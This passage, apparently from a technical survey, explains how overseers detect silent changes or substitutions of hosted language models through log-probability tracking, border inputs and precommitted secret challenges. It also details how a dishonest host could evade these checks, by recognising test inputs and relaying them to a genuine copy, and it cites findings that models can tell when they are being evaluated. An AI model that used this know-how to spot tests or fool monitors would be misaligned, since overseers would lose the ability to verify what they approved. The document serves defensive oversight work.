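Making these inputs requires the original weights, so only the developer can make them for a closed model. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) shows that the inputs' sensitivity to small weight changes can also help a dishonest host recognise them as tests.

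### Tracking log-probabilities

An overseer who can see log-probabilities can detect small changes to the weights without access to the weights or a specially designed input. In the log-probability tracking method of Chauvin and colleagues, the overseer sends the letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Fine-tuning and quantization typically change weights throughout a model, so they slightly shift its output probabilities for almost every prompt, including this one.

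A small shift in a token's probability is hard to detect from the tokens alone. Suppose a change to the weights lowers the probability from 73% to 72%. An overseer who sees only the tokens would need about 30,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The token's log-probability falls from −0.315 to −0.329, and an overseer who can see log-probabilities may detect this with a handful of requests if the server's own fluctuations are smaller than the drop.

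Because of those fluctuations, the method compares averages. Let a_i be the average log-probability of token i over N earlier requests, b_i its average over N later ones, and m the number of different tokens that appear in any of the lists. The test statistic is

S = (1/m) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|.

Endpoints return between 5 and 20 log-probabilities at a time, so a token may be missing from some lists. When a token is missing from a list, the method gives it the lowest value in that list, since its true value can't be higher.

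Suppose three tokens averaged −0.50, −1.60 and −2.30 last week and average −0.53, −1.52 and −2.37 today. The absolute differences are 0.03, 0.08 and 0.07, and their mean is S = 0.06. The overseer judges whether S is unusually large with a permutation test on the requests from both weeks, as in Model Equality Testing.

To compare this method with others, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model, some barely different from the original. The alterations are ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA fine-tuning (which uses less compute and trains a small add-on to the weights), setting some weights to zero, and adding random noise. They applied TinyChange to five open models.

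The score is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that a test gives a higher value when it compares the original with an altered version than when it compares the original with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
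| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy. Log-probability tracking's advantage in accuracy was greatest for very small changes. It reliably detected a copy with about 0.1% of its weights set to zero. The algebra questions reliably detected the change only when about 6% of the weights were set to zero, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices, and $0.14 pays for one request an hour. A test combines many requests, so gathering enough evidence can take hours.

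Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's log-probabilities with the previous day's and flagged only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual variation. This gave 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the weights to stay the same.

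Nobody outside the hosts knows how many of the 37 were real changes to a model. The researchers asked four hosts about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. In one case at the host Chutes, the decoded tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

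The main obstacle is that most endpoints on OpenRouter don't return log-probabilities. Hosts can also raise the cost of each request, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter.

### Why a near-tie is sensitive

For endpoints that return only text, the follow-up paper by Chauvin and colleagues uses a method called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). It relies on "border inputs", which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie, or almost tie, for the highest score.

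Suppose two tokens each have a score of 2, and fine-tuning raises the first score by 0.01. The table shows the first token's probability before and after the change, calculated with the temperature formula. For comparison, it also includes a prompt on which the tokens start with scores of 2 and 1.

| Temperature | Tied tokens, before | Tied tokens, after | Clear favourite, before | Clear favourite, after |
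| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% | 100% | 100% |

At temperature 1, neither prompt is much use for detecting a small change to the weights. At a very low temperature, the change shifts the tied prompt's output from an even split between tokens to almost always the same token, and a few requests are enough to notice. The other prompt produces its most likely token every time, both before and after the change.

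Chauvin and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, which determines how well any test can do. Let p_i be the probability of token i at temperature T, and let v_i be the rate at which its score moves as the weights change in some direction. Their expression for the squared ratio is then equivalent to

SNR² = (1/T²) [Σ p_i v_i² − (Σ p_i v_i)²].

The part in square brackets is the variance of the v_i. It is zero if all the scores move together, because the probabilities then stay the same. For a small change of size ε and n answers, the best possible test with a 5% false-alarm rate misses the change with a probability of about

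Φ(1.645 − ε√n · SNR),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If SNR is zero, the test misses 95% of changes, no better than flagging endpoints at random. If ε√n · SNR reaches 3.29, it misses 5%. Doubling SNR means that the overseer needs only a quarter as many answers.

With two tokens, the formula becomes SNR² = p₁p₂(v₁ − v₂)²/T². If their logits are equal, p₁p₂ is 1/4 at every temperature, so SNR² grows without limit as T falls. If one logit is higher by 1, p₁p₂ shrinks much faster than T² as T falls, so p₁p₂/T² drops from 0.20 at T = 1 to 0.0045 at T = 0.1 and less than a millionth at T = 0.05.

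The general theorem depends on k, the number of tokens that share the highest score:

- If k = 1, SNR² → 0 as T → 0.
- If k ≥ 2, SNR² → ∞ as T → 0, unless the change moves all the tied scores by exactly the same amount.

The researchers call this a phase transition because detection goes from nearly impossible to very easy depending on whether there is a tie. The theorem holds whatever the model's weights are, so an overseer can use it without knowing them.

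Scores with unlimited digits should almost never tie exactly. But computers round the scores, and the rounding varies with the batch of requests, so near-ties behave like ties. When an endpoint returns different first tokens for the same prompt at temperature zero, the overseer has probably found a border input. The variation that makes it hard to compare texts directly thus helps the overseer find these inputs.

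### Finding and checking border inputs

To set up B3IT, the overseer sends many single-token prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature available. Any prompt that produces more than one first token counts as a border input. Three tries will miss a border input with two equally likely first tokens a quarter of the time, but when border inputs are rare, more tries per prompt would increase the total number of requests needed to find one. If one prompt in a hundred is a border input, finding one takes about 399 requests on average with three tries per prompt, and about 456 with four.

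The overseer then sends each border input 50 more times and records which tokens appear. To check the model later, the overseer sends each of these inputs a few more times. In the simplest version of the test, any token that appears in one set of answers but not the other triggers an alarm.

This test has two error bounds. Suppose the model hasn't changed and picks evenly among k tied tokens. With n₁ reference answers and n₂ later ones, the false-alarm rate is at most

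k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂.

Each term limits the chance that one set of answers leaves out a token. If the model has changed so that it picks from a different set of tokens, the probability of missing the change is at most

p₁^n₁ · p₂^n₂,

where p₁ is the share of the old tokens that are still possible, and p₂ is the share of the new tokens that were possible before.

With two tied tokens and 50 reference answers, the chance that the reference answers leave out one of the tokens is 2 × (1/2)⁵⁰, which is negligible. With three later answers, the chance of leaving one out is 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, so a quarter of checks on an unchanged model would raise a false alarm. With ten, the rate is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. If the model now always gives one of the two tokens, p₁ = 1/2 and p₂ = 1, and the chance of missing the change is at most (1/2)⁵⁰.

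Real ties are often uneven, and then the first bound no longer holds. If an unchanged model gives one token 90% of the time, ten later answers will all be that token 35% of the time. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore measured how far the frequencies had moved, and averaged this over five border inputs with three later answers each. The measure is the total variation distance,

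TV = ½ Σ_i |P(i) − Q(i)|,

where P and Q are the old and new frequencies. If the reference is an even split, three identical answers give TV = 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. All five inputs would have to give three identical answers for the average to reach 0.5. On an unchanged model with five even ties, this happens by chance about once in a thousand checks. An hourly test with that threshold would still raise eight or nine false alarms a year.

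### How well border inputs work

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, making 15 requests an hour. For the same money, the next-best text-only method, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the only change to the model was a single step of fine-tuning on one example.

Chauvin and colleagues then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which covered 78 models from 34 hosts. They found at least one on 78% of the endpoints, and at least five on 69%. These figures exclude endpoints that charged more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. The method failed completely on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the overseer couldn't see the first token.

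The number of border inputs also depended on the host. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 157 on DeepInfra's service after 999 requests, and none on DeepSeek's own service after 6,000. DeepSeek's serving software may keep the order of additions fixed, which would remove the variation that reveals a near-tie. Raising the temperature slightly produces more border inputs, but they are less sensitive.

An overseer has to search each endpoint separately for border inputs. A border input on one host was more likely than other prompts to be one on another host serving the same model (odds ratio 2.4), but barely more likely on a host serving a different model (1.07). *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) notes that the overseer may also have to search again after every change, because the near-ties may have moved. It instead proposes using a fixed set of ordinary prompts for all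 endpoints and combining the evidence from successive checks with e-values. An e-value is a score that averages at most 1 as long as nothing has changed. If an overseer multiplies the e-values from successive checks, the chance that the product ever reaches 100 on an unchanged endpoint is at most 1%, however long the monitoring goes on. This avoids the build-up of false alarms from repeating an ordinary test.

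Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 endpoints with B3IT once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the host had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 on 29 January 2026. Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on different hosts, a few days after Together had redirected its own version of that model to a newer one, but this is only circumstantial evidence.

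The confirmed case shows B3IT works on a live service. But it involved a switch to a different model twice the size, which cruder tests would probably have caught too. The evidence that B3IT can detect very small changes still comes from the laboratory.

### From an alarm to an explanation

An overseer can't tell from a canary alarm alone what caused it, since anything from a new graphics card to a backdoor can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Chauvin and colleagues therefore suggest using log-probability tracking as a cheap first check, followed by a closer investigation if it detects a change. The overseer might then repeat the original safety evaluations, run a fingerprint classifier to see whether the model family has changed, and ask the host for an explanation.

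The host may not provide one, as Chauvin and colleagues found. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines whether hosts' public documentation lets outsiders work out when a model changed.

The strength of an alarm is also a poor measure of how much the change matters. In the example of the tied tokens, a shift of 0.01 in one score moved a probability from 50% to almost 100%, yet most users would never notice it. An important change may also leave the canary unaffected. For example, a host could shorten answers by making the model more likely to stop, which may leave the first token unchanged. An intruder could also insert a backdoor that acts only on a rare trigger and try to disturb other answers as little as possible.

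The baseline can include some harmless variation. Ristea and Mavroudis found that OpenAI's services rotate through many configurations, and reference answers collected over several days would cover more of these than answers collected in a few minutes. But if the host later adds a new type of server, it may still set off a false alarm.

Small LoRA changes are harder to detect. No method detected them well in the first TinyChange study, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to how little LoRA moves the weights. After one training step on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the distance between the old and new weights was 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ with LoRA, about 3,000 times less. LoRA took 256 steps to move the weights about as far as one ordinary step. Larger LoRA changes are detectable. Bai and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples with a learning rate ten times as high, and their five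 inputs detected the LoRA copies at least 99.8% of the time. However, an intruder may not need to move the weights far to change the behaviour they care about.

Every canary also depends on when and where the overseer recorded the baseline. Bai and colleagues take their reference answers from a trusted copy of the weights. Log-probability tracking and B3IT usually take theirs from the endpoint, so they can't reveal tampering from before the first recording. A trusted copy on the overseer's own computers doesn't fully solve this, because hardware and software that differ from the endpoint's can move the near-ties and cause false alarms.

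The overseer should therefore record the baseline during the model's approval evaluation, from the same endpoint. Later checks can then show whether the endpoint has changed since then. After each authorised update, the overseer has to evaluate the model again and record a new baseline. Without the new evaluation, an intruder could alter the model during the update, and the overseer would record the altered model's answers as the new baseline.

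## A precommitted secret challenge protocol, step by step

A recorded baseline lets an overseer test an endpoint, but a host that fails may object that the overseer picked the questions or the pass mark afterwards. The overseer can answer this objection by fixing the whole test beforehand and publishing a hash of it, while keeping the questions secret until the test is over.

A challenge is a question with a list of acceptable answers. In *Forty Questions*, Tapan Parikh gives the example of a model that names "petrichor" as a smell where most models say "lavender", and says it again when asked again. "Name a smell" would be a good challenge for that model, with "petrichor" as the acceptable answer. A test made of such challenges could run as follows:

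1. Enrol the reference model by asking it every candidate question many times in a trusted setting. Record the acceptable answers and how often the model departs from them.
2. Draw the challenges for the test at random from this pool.
3. Decide how many to send, how to score them and how many failures will raise an alarm.
4. Publish a salted hash of all these choices, meaning a hash that includes a random string.
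5. Send the challenges at unpredictable times through ordinary accounts, mixed with normal requests.
6. Score the answers by the rule fixed in step 3.
7. Reveal the used challenges and retire them.
8. After an alarm, follow a response agreed in advance.

### Enrolling the reference model

The choice of questions depends on what the overseer wants to detect. One-word questions like Parikh's can reveal that a different model is answering, but detecting small changes to the weights requires the sensitive inputs used as canaries. Parikh chose questions using half of each model's answers and tested them on the other half. Ten chosen questions, asked twice each, identified the model 81% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. An overseer should also keep the answers used to choose questions separate from those used to test them, because questions picked for doing well on one set usually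 do a little worse on the next.

Parikh's audit also shows how a baseline can become contaminated. Parikh collected the reference answers through OpenRouter's default routing, which may have sent some questions to the endpoints that Parikh later flagged. Parikh estimated that the four flagged endpoints supplied between 0.5% and 17% of the reference answers for the models they claimed to serve. All four still failed when Parikh took new references from other hosts of the same models. An overseer with access to the weights can avoid the problem by enrolling the model on its own computers.

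If only the developer has the weights, the overseer has to send every question to the developer's servers, where staff could read it in the logs. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. Evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts using hardware that encrypts its memory, so the evaluators did not see the weights and the developer did not see the prompts. They were measuring safety, but an overseer could enrol challenges the same way. The most sensitive canary inputs could then raise false alarms, though, as they could with any copy run on different hardware.

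Enrolment must also cover the normal differences between honest hosts. *API-TAIL* sets a useful standard by requiring a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on every honest endpoint, not just on average. A low average could still include one honest host that failed nearly every time.

### What the commitment proves

The published hash should cover the questions, the acceptable answers, the number of challenges, the scoring rule and the alarm threshold. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, similarly published one SHA-256 hash that fixes the parameters of 1,200 hidden questions, and others that fix the wording and the grading software.

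In *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, Yisen Xi advises auditors to post a hash of their conclusions in a public, timestamped place before anyone reveals the model's identity, because their own dated logs are weaker evidence of when they reached them. Xi's main case, an anonymous model that turned out to be GLM-5.3-Flash, relied on such logs.

A Merkle tree, which *PrivaDE* (2025) uses for data marketplaces, lets the overseer prove that one question was in the pool without revealing the others. A single hash of the whole pool would require revealing every question. To build the tree, the overseer hashes each challenge separately, hashes the results in pairs, repeats until one hash remains, and publishes only that hash. To open one challenge out of 1,024, the overseer reveals that challenge and ten other hashes, and anyone can then recompute the published hash. Each challenge needs its own random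 string, because opening one challenge would reveal a string it shared with the others.

When the overseer opens the commitment, everyone can confirm that the questions, answers and pass mark are the ones fixed beforehand. The host can search its logs for the questions, and others can run them on a trusted copy of the model to check the acceptable answers.

The commitment proves nothing about the model. An honest host will fail a properly committed test if the overseer enrolled the wrong version. The commitment also doesn't prove that the overseer recorded the endpoint's answers truthfully or reported every test. An overseer could commit to ten tests and publish only the one that the host failed, so it should number its commitments and eventually open all of them.

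### How many challenges to send

Suppose a host sends a share s of requests to another model, and a challenge that reaches that model exposes it with probability d. If the genuine model always passes and the host routes each request independently, the chance that all n challenges pass is

(1 − sd)ⁿ.

With s = 0.1 and d = 0.5, each challenge has a 5% chance of exposing the substitution. The host passes 20 challenges with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and 60 challenges with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. To keep the chance of missing the substitution to η, the overseer needs

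n = ln η / ln(1 − sd).

For η = 5%, this gives 59 challenges. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to plan audits in which the auditor poses as an ordinary user and then demands a proof of the computation. In the paper's example, the host cheats on 10% of requests and a check exposes 1% of the bad answers, so the auditor needs about 3,000 requests.

The genuine model will sometimes fail a challenge too. Suppose it does so 2% of the time, and the overseer raises an alarm at four or more failures out of 60. If each challenge fails with probability p, the chance of an alarm is

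1 − Σ_{k=0}^{3} C(60, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k challenges from 60. For an honest host, p = 0.02 and the false-alarm rate is 3.2%. For the cheating host,

p = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068,

and the power is 59%. The random-number test of Zhang, Zhang and Qin uses the same kind of rule. It fixes the threshold and the number of queries before sending the suspect endpoint anything. The table shows what happens with other choices.

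| Challenges | Failures that raise an alarm | False-alarm rate | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 3 | 11.9% | 78% |
| 60 | 4 | 3.2% | 59% |
| 60 | 5 | 0.7% | 39% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.7% | 88% |

Repeating the test makes catching a cheating host more likely, but it also adds false alarms. Three monthly tests with the four-failure rule would have a 93% chance of catching the cheating host at least once. Over a year of monthly tests, an honest host would have about a one in three chance of triggering at least one alarm.

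These figures depend on the estimate of the honest failure rate. If the overseer saw 10 failures in 500 enrolment answers, the best estimate would be 2%, but a true rate of 3.5% would still be plausible. At 3.5%, the false-alarm rate for four failures in 60 would be 16%. Enrolment should therefore use far more queries than any single test.

The overseer also has to decide in advance when to stop. An honest host that fails 2% of challenges will reach four failures after 200 challenges on average, so an overseer who keeps going until the fourth failure will eventually accuse every host, including honest ones. Methods designed for continuous monitoring, such as e-values, avoid this problem but can have much less statistical power. In an experiment on closed models in *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), one such method detected 9% of substitutes, compared with 82% for a method designed for a fixed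 length.

The value of d is the hardest to know. The overseer can measure it for likely substitutes by asking them the same questions. But a lightly altered copy of the genuine model may fail only slightly more often than the original, in which case the test has almost no power, however many challenges it contains.

### What follows from an alarm

Suppose the overseer initially put the chance of this kind of cheating at 10%. An alarm under the four-failure rule raises that estimate to 67%, and a pass lowers it to 4.5%. An alarm is a good reason to investigate but not enough to accuse anyone.

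A sensible first response is to send a second, larger batch of unused challenges from different accounts. If the second batch has 200 challenges and a threshold of ten failures, an honest host would fail both batches about once in 4,000 tests, while the cheating host would fail both 52% of the time. This calculation assumes that honest failures are random. A harmless but lasting difference, such as a new graphics card, could make an honest host fail both.

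Billed token counts can help explain a failure. Parikh compared the number of input tokens that hosts of the same model charged for the same message. A higher count suggests that the host adds text or formats messages differently. All four flagged endpoints charged for more tokens than most other hosts of the same model, but so did 15 endpoints that passed. At the flagged Kimi K2.5 endpoint, the surplus fell from 19 tokens to 1 when Parikh supplied a system prompt, which suggests that the prompt had replaced the host's default one. An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick charged for the same number of tokens as Google's Gemma 4 would, and it called itself Gemma 4. This evidence and the endpoint's answers made a strong case for substitution.

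Failures can also come from ordinary software faults. vLLM is a widely used program for running models. Its *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to use the program to reproduce the official results of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Part of the fix was updating the model's chat template, which formats a conversation before the model reads it.

The overseer and the host should agree beforehand what happens while the cause is unknown. For a high-risk use, the overseer might suspend its approval until someone has repeated the safety evaluations. For an ordinary chatbot, it might only ask for an explanation within a few days.

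### Public and private questions

Other researchers can't repeat a test that uses secret questions, but a host can prepare for public ones. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore propose using both. Anyone can use the public set to check the endpoint, while the overseer keeps a private set and replaces it over time. A host that has changed the model and tuned the new one to give the old answers to the public questions will pass the public set but may fail the private one. This difference in results would reveal both the change and the attempt to hide it.

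The comparison works best if the overseer splits one pool of questions at random into public and private sets, so that neither set is harder. Suppose an endpoint passes all 60 public questions and fails 6 of 60 private ones. If failures were equally likely in both sets, all six would fall in the private set only 1.4% of the time. The result would be fairly good evidence that the host had adapted to the public set.

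Revealing private questions after use lets others check the commitment and adds new questions to the public set. Ristea and Mavroudis haven't tested the scheme or said how often the private set should change.

### Keeping and sharing the secrets

Nobody who runs the endpoint should know the challenges. The developer of an open-weight model can hold them when testing independent hosts, but a developer that serves its own model can't credibly test itself. An outside auditor or regulator is better in that case, especially if insiders are the concern. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for sealed exams for AI models, restricts the questions to a small committee under conflict-of-interest rules and publishes a hash of the encrypted archive. A small committee also suits an overseer, because each additional person who knows the questions could leak them.

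Each use makes the challenges less secret, even without a leak. The host has a log of every question it received, so if it later works out that one account belonged to the overseer, it can pick out everything that account asked. If the host learned half the pool this way and relayed those challenges to a genuine copy, the failure rate in the earlier example would fall from 6.8% to 4.4%, and the power of the 60-challenge test would drop from 59% to 27%.

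The safest policy is to use each challenge once. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) does this for benchmarks by generating private questions that expire after one round. A monthly test of 60 challenges would use 720 a year. Enrolling each with 50 answers would take 36,000 short requests, or about $4 at the average price Bruckner paid for one-word answers. The harder part is probably finding 720 ordinary-looking questions that only one model answers in a particular way.

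Planted pairs are easier to produce in bulk. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) added 24,576 of them to Llama 3.1 8B without making the model less useful. That is enough to use 60 a month for 34 years. They wanted so many partly because used pairs leak and several hosts might cooperate to evade detection. But the pairs wouldn't reveal tampering, because they survived further training.

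Several overseers could divide a pool of challenges among themselves, with a separate commitment for each part. A leak would then spoil only one part and show roughly where it came from. The overseers would also gain power by combining their results. An overseer with 20 challenges and an alarm at three failures has a false-alarm rate of 0.7% and a power of 15% against the cheating host. Three such overseers who combine their 60 answers and raise an alarm at five failures have the same false-alarm rate and a power of 39%. They have to agree on the combined rule before the test, and their tests have to cover the same period and the same version of the model.

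### Updates and re-enrolment

After an authorised update and the new evaluation it requires, the overseer has to enrol the unused questions on the new version and publish a new commitment. If the host introduces the update gradually, both versions are legitimate for a while, and the overseer can accept answers from both or pause the test. *Contagious Fingerprints* recommends rerunning any audit that overlaps with an update instead of reusing old references.

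The developer should tell the overseer about updates before they go live. Otherwise the developer could later blame any failure on an update, and an insider's change could pass as one.

Re-enrolling a model automatically after an alarm would be a mistake. The Stability Monitor service in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* makes an endpoint's latest answers the new baseline whenever it detects a change. That suits a service that reports how often endpoints change, but an overseer who did the same would accept a tampered model's answers as the baseline after a single alarm.

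An overseer checking a reseller can avoid some of this work by querying the developer's official endpoint at the same time. *Contagious Fingerprints* advises collecting these reference answers within the same minute. But this only compares the two services. If the developer's endpoint has changed since its approval and the reseller forwards requests to it, both will give the same new answers.

### Does anyone run such a protocol?

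No deployed service appears to combine secret challenges, a published commitment and unannounced testing to check a model's identity. Several services and experiments use some of these elements.

Developers of open-weight models publish test suites for companies that host their models. Moonshot's suite, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, first checks that a host enforces the right settings, then runs benchmarks for images, long answers, tool use and coding. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics cards each. Moonshot built the suite after finding that wrong sampling settings had caused many of the poor scores users reported, and it plans to keep a public leaderboard. An earlier Moonshot test, which EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* adapts, replays a published set of prompts and compares the endpoint's tool use with published official answers.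 MiniMax offers a similar verifier for its M2 model.

OpenAI has a public test for hosts of its open-weight gpt-oss models. According to *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025), a correct host should produce no invalid requests and score above 90% on two measures of tool use. Kundel calls the test largely a "smoke test", a quick check for major faults.

These suites help honest hosts find mistakes, and publishing the questions makes that easier. But a dishonest host could recognise the questions and send them to a genuine copy of the model.

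Stability Monitor comes closer to continuous oversight, sending 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and publishing the results. In trials it detected changes of model family, version, serving software and precision at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. However, a host could learn to recognise the monitor's fixed set of prompts.

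Researchers have tested other elements separately. Parikh's scoring program correctly identified all ten models behind random code names on a second host, and it recorded its guesses before anyone read the key to the names. Bruckner registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main data collection, and reported a later change to the limit on answer length. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, a trusted auditor enrols each model beforehand, sets the thresholds and keeps a secret key that determines which words the model favours in the summaries of its reasoning. The host has to cooperate by running the auditor's add-on to the model. The method checks only the summary, so another model could still have written the answer.

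### What the protocol assumes

The protocol can give a misleading result unless five assumptions hold:

- The baseline is sound, meaning that nobody tampered with the model before enrolment.
- The challenges stay secret until the overseer has used them. This includes the time during enrolment, when the host or developer may be able to read them.
- The challenges look like ordinary requests. Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based test to work with ordinary user prompts for this reason.
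- Only the intended model gives the acceptable answers. A substitute that gives them as reliably as the genuine model makes the test useless.
- The same model answers both the tests and the real work, so the host isn't relaying challenges to a genuine copy.

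## When the host can tell challenges from ordinary requests

A secret challenge gives useful evidence about a dishonest host only if the host treats it like any other request. Cai and colleagues list detecting test questions among the countermeasures a host might use, but published detection rates usually don't account for it. The power figures for *API-TAIL* assume that the host picks at random which requests to divert. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of services that resell access to models, simulated hosts that replaced 10% of a model's answers with a weaker model's. Its accuracy test flagged about 94% of these mixtures when the advertised model was Opus and about half when it was Astra, but neither figure covers a host that learns to recognise the test questions.

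### Why sensitive inputs stand out

Hoque, Riya and colleagues prove in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (November 2026) that the sensitivity that makes canary inputs useful can also give them away.

Let T be a collection of possible alterations, such as fine-tuning, quantization and backdoors, with a probability for each. The sensitivity s(x) of an input x is the probability that a model altered at random from T answers it differently from the original. If F is the distribution of challenges and G the distribution of ordinary inputs, the margin between them is

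D = E_F[s(x)] − E_G[s(x)].

A classifier's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of challenges it flags and the share of ordinary inputs it does not flag, so guessing scores 50%. The theorem is that some classifier has a balanced accuracy of at least (1 + D)/2.

To prove it, draw one altered model from T and flag every input that this model answers differently from the original. By the definition of s, this rule flags a challenge with probability E_F[s] and an ordinary input with probability E_G[s]. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

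(E_F[s] + 1 − E_G[s]) / 2 = (1 + D) / 2,

and the best possible classifier does at least as well.

Hoque and colleagues estimated D for five published methods for making sensitive images. With one method, IBSF, alterations changed the answers to 45.8% of the challenges and 7.1% of ordinary images. That gives D = 0.387 and a balanced accuracy of at least 1.387/2, or 69.3%.

The theorem also limits how sensitive a well-hidden challenge can be. If no classifier is to have a balanced accuracy above 55%, D can't exceed 0.10. But because D is a difference rather than a ratio, the theorem leaves room for challenges that are both efficient and hard to spot, at least where ordinary answers rarely change. Suppose alterations change 0.1% of ordinary answers and 5% of the answers to challenges. The challenges are then fifty times as sensitive, yet D is only 0.049 and the theorem guarantees a balanced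 accuracy of just 52.5%.

The challenges from all five methods were much easier to recognise than they had to be. Classifiers trained on examples from one method recognised 96% to 100% of that method's challenges on average, and wrongly flagged at most 5% of ordinary images. The sensitive samples of He, Zhang and Lee had a D of only 0.059, which guarantees 53% accuracy, but the classifiers recognised 99.8% of them. Hoque and colleagues suggest that much of the signal came from traces left by the way each method constructs its images, rather than from sensitivity itself.

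### What recognition did to the five methods

Hoque and colleagues considered a host that relays every challenge it recognises to a copy of the original model. They calculated how many queries an overseer would then need for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed answers.

| Source of the images | Answers changed, no filtering | Answers changed, with filtering | Queries needed with filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
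| IBSF | 45.8% | 0.016% | 96,400 |
| SDBF | 49.4% | at most 0.002% | at least 708,000 |
| Sensitive samples (SSF) | 13.0% | 0.010% | 151,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 0.38% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 0.61% | 2,589 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 7.0% | 221 |

IBSF would need about 30 queries if the host did not filter requests. When the host did filter them, the overseer would have done better to send ordinary images than to use any of the five methods.

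But the figure of 221 is an average over very different alterations, and heavy quantization and pruning account for much of it. Fine-tuning only the last layer changed 0.24% of ordinary answers, compared with 15.5% of the answers to IBSF challenges before filtering. At the lower rate, the overseer would need about 6,500 ordinary images to see ten changes. Ordinary inputs are therefore worst at detecting the light alterations that sensitive inputs are meant to catch.

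How well the host can recognise challenges also depends on whether it knows the method. When Hoque and colleagues trained classifiers on four methods and tested them on the fifth, the classifiers still recognised at least 98% of the challenges from IBSF, SDBF and SSF, but only 54% from PublicCheck and 66% from MiSentry. The overseer did best when a classifier trained only on MiSentry was tested on PublicCheck challenges, where 66 queries were enough. Keeping the method secret may help the overseer, but how much depends on how far the method differs from published ones.

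Attempts to hide the challenges better made them less sensitive. Tightening a constraint in MiSentry cut recognition from 95% to 72% in one setting, but also cut the share of changed answers from 26.8% to 17.6%. Hoque and colleagues then designed MAZE, which keeps challenges close to ordinary images in the model's internal representation. Classifiers recognised only 60% of its challenges, partly because it left a quarter of the images unmodified. Answers to the modified challenges changed 7.2% of the time, hardly more often than answers to ordinary images, and a check using them would need 216 queries before any filtering.

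All these experiments used image classifiers that return a single label, but the theorem also applies to language models because its proof doesn't depend on images. For a language model, s(x) can be the probability that an altered copy gives an answer outside the recorded list. The theorem then covers the border inputs in B3IT, which an overseer chooses because they are far more sensitive than ordinary prompts.

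The recognition rates and query counts don't apply to language models. Optimising an image can leave traces that a plainly worded question wouldn't have, and requests to a language model vary more than pictures from one dataset. But the classifiers ignored the timing of queries and each account's history, which a real host could use. Hoque and colleagues cite, but did not test, the sensitive inputs that Bai and colleagues made for language models.

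Models can also notice tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models distinguished test transcripts from real ones well above chance, though less reliably than people did.

### The novice and the two grandmasters

Passing a challenge to someone who can answer it is a much older trick than language models. *Complexity of distance fraud attacks in graph-based distance bounding* (2014) retells a puzzle that the mathematician John Conway posed in 1976, in which a little girl plays two chess grandmasters by post. She takes white against one and black against the other, and forwards each grandmaster's moves to the other. She wins one game or draws both without knowing anything about chess. Each grandmaster would correctly conclude that a strong player chose the moves, but would be wrong about who that player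 was.

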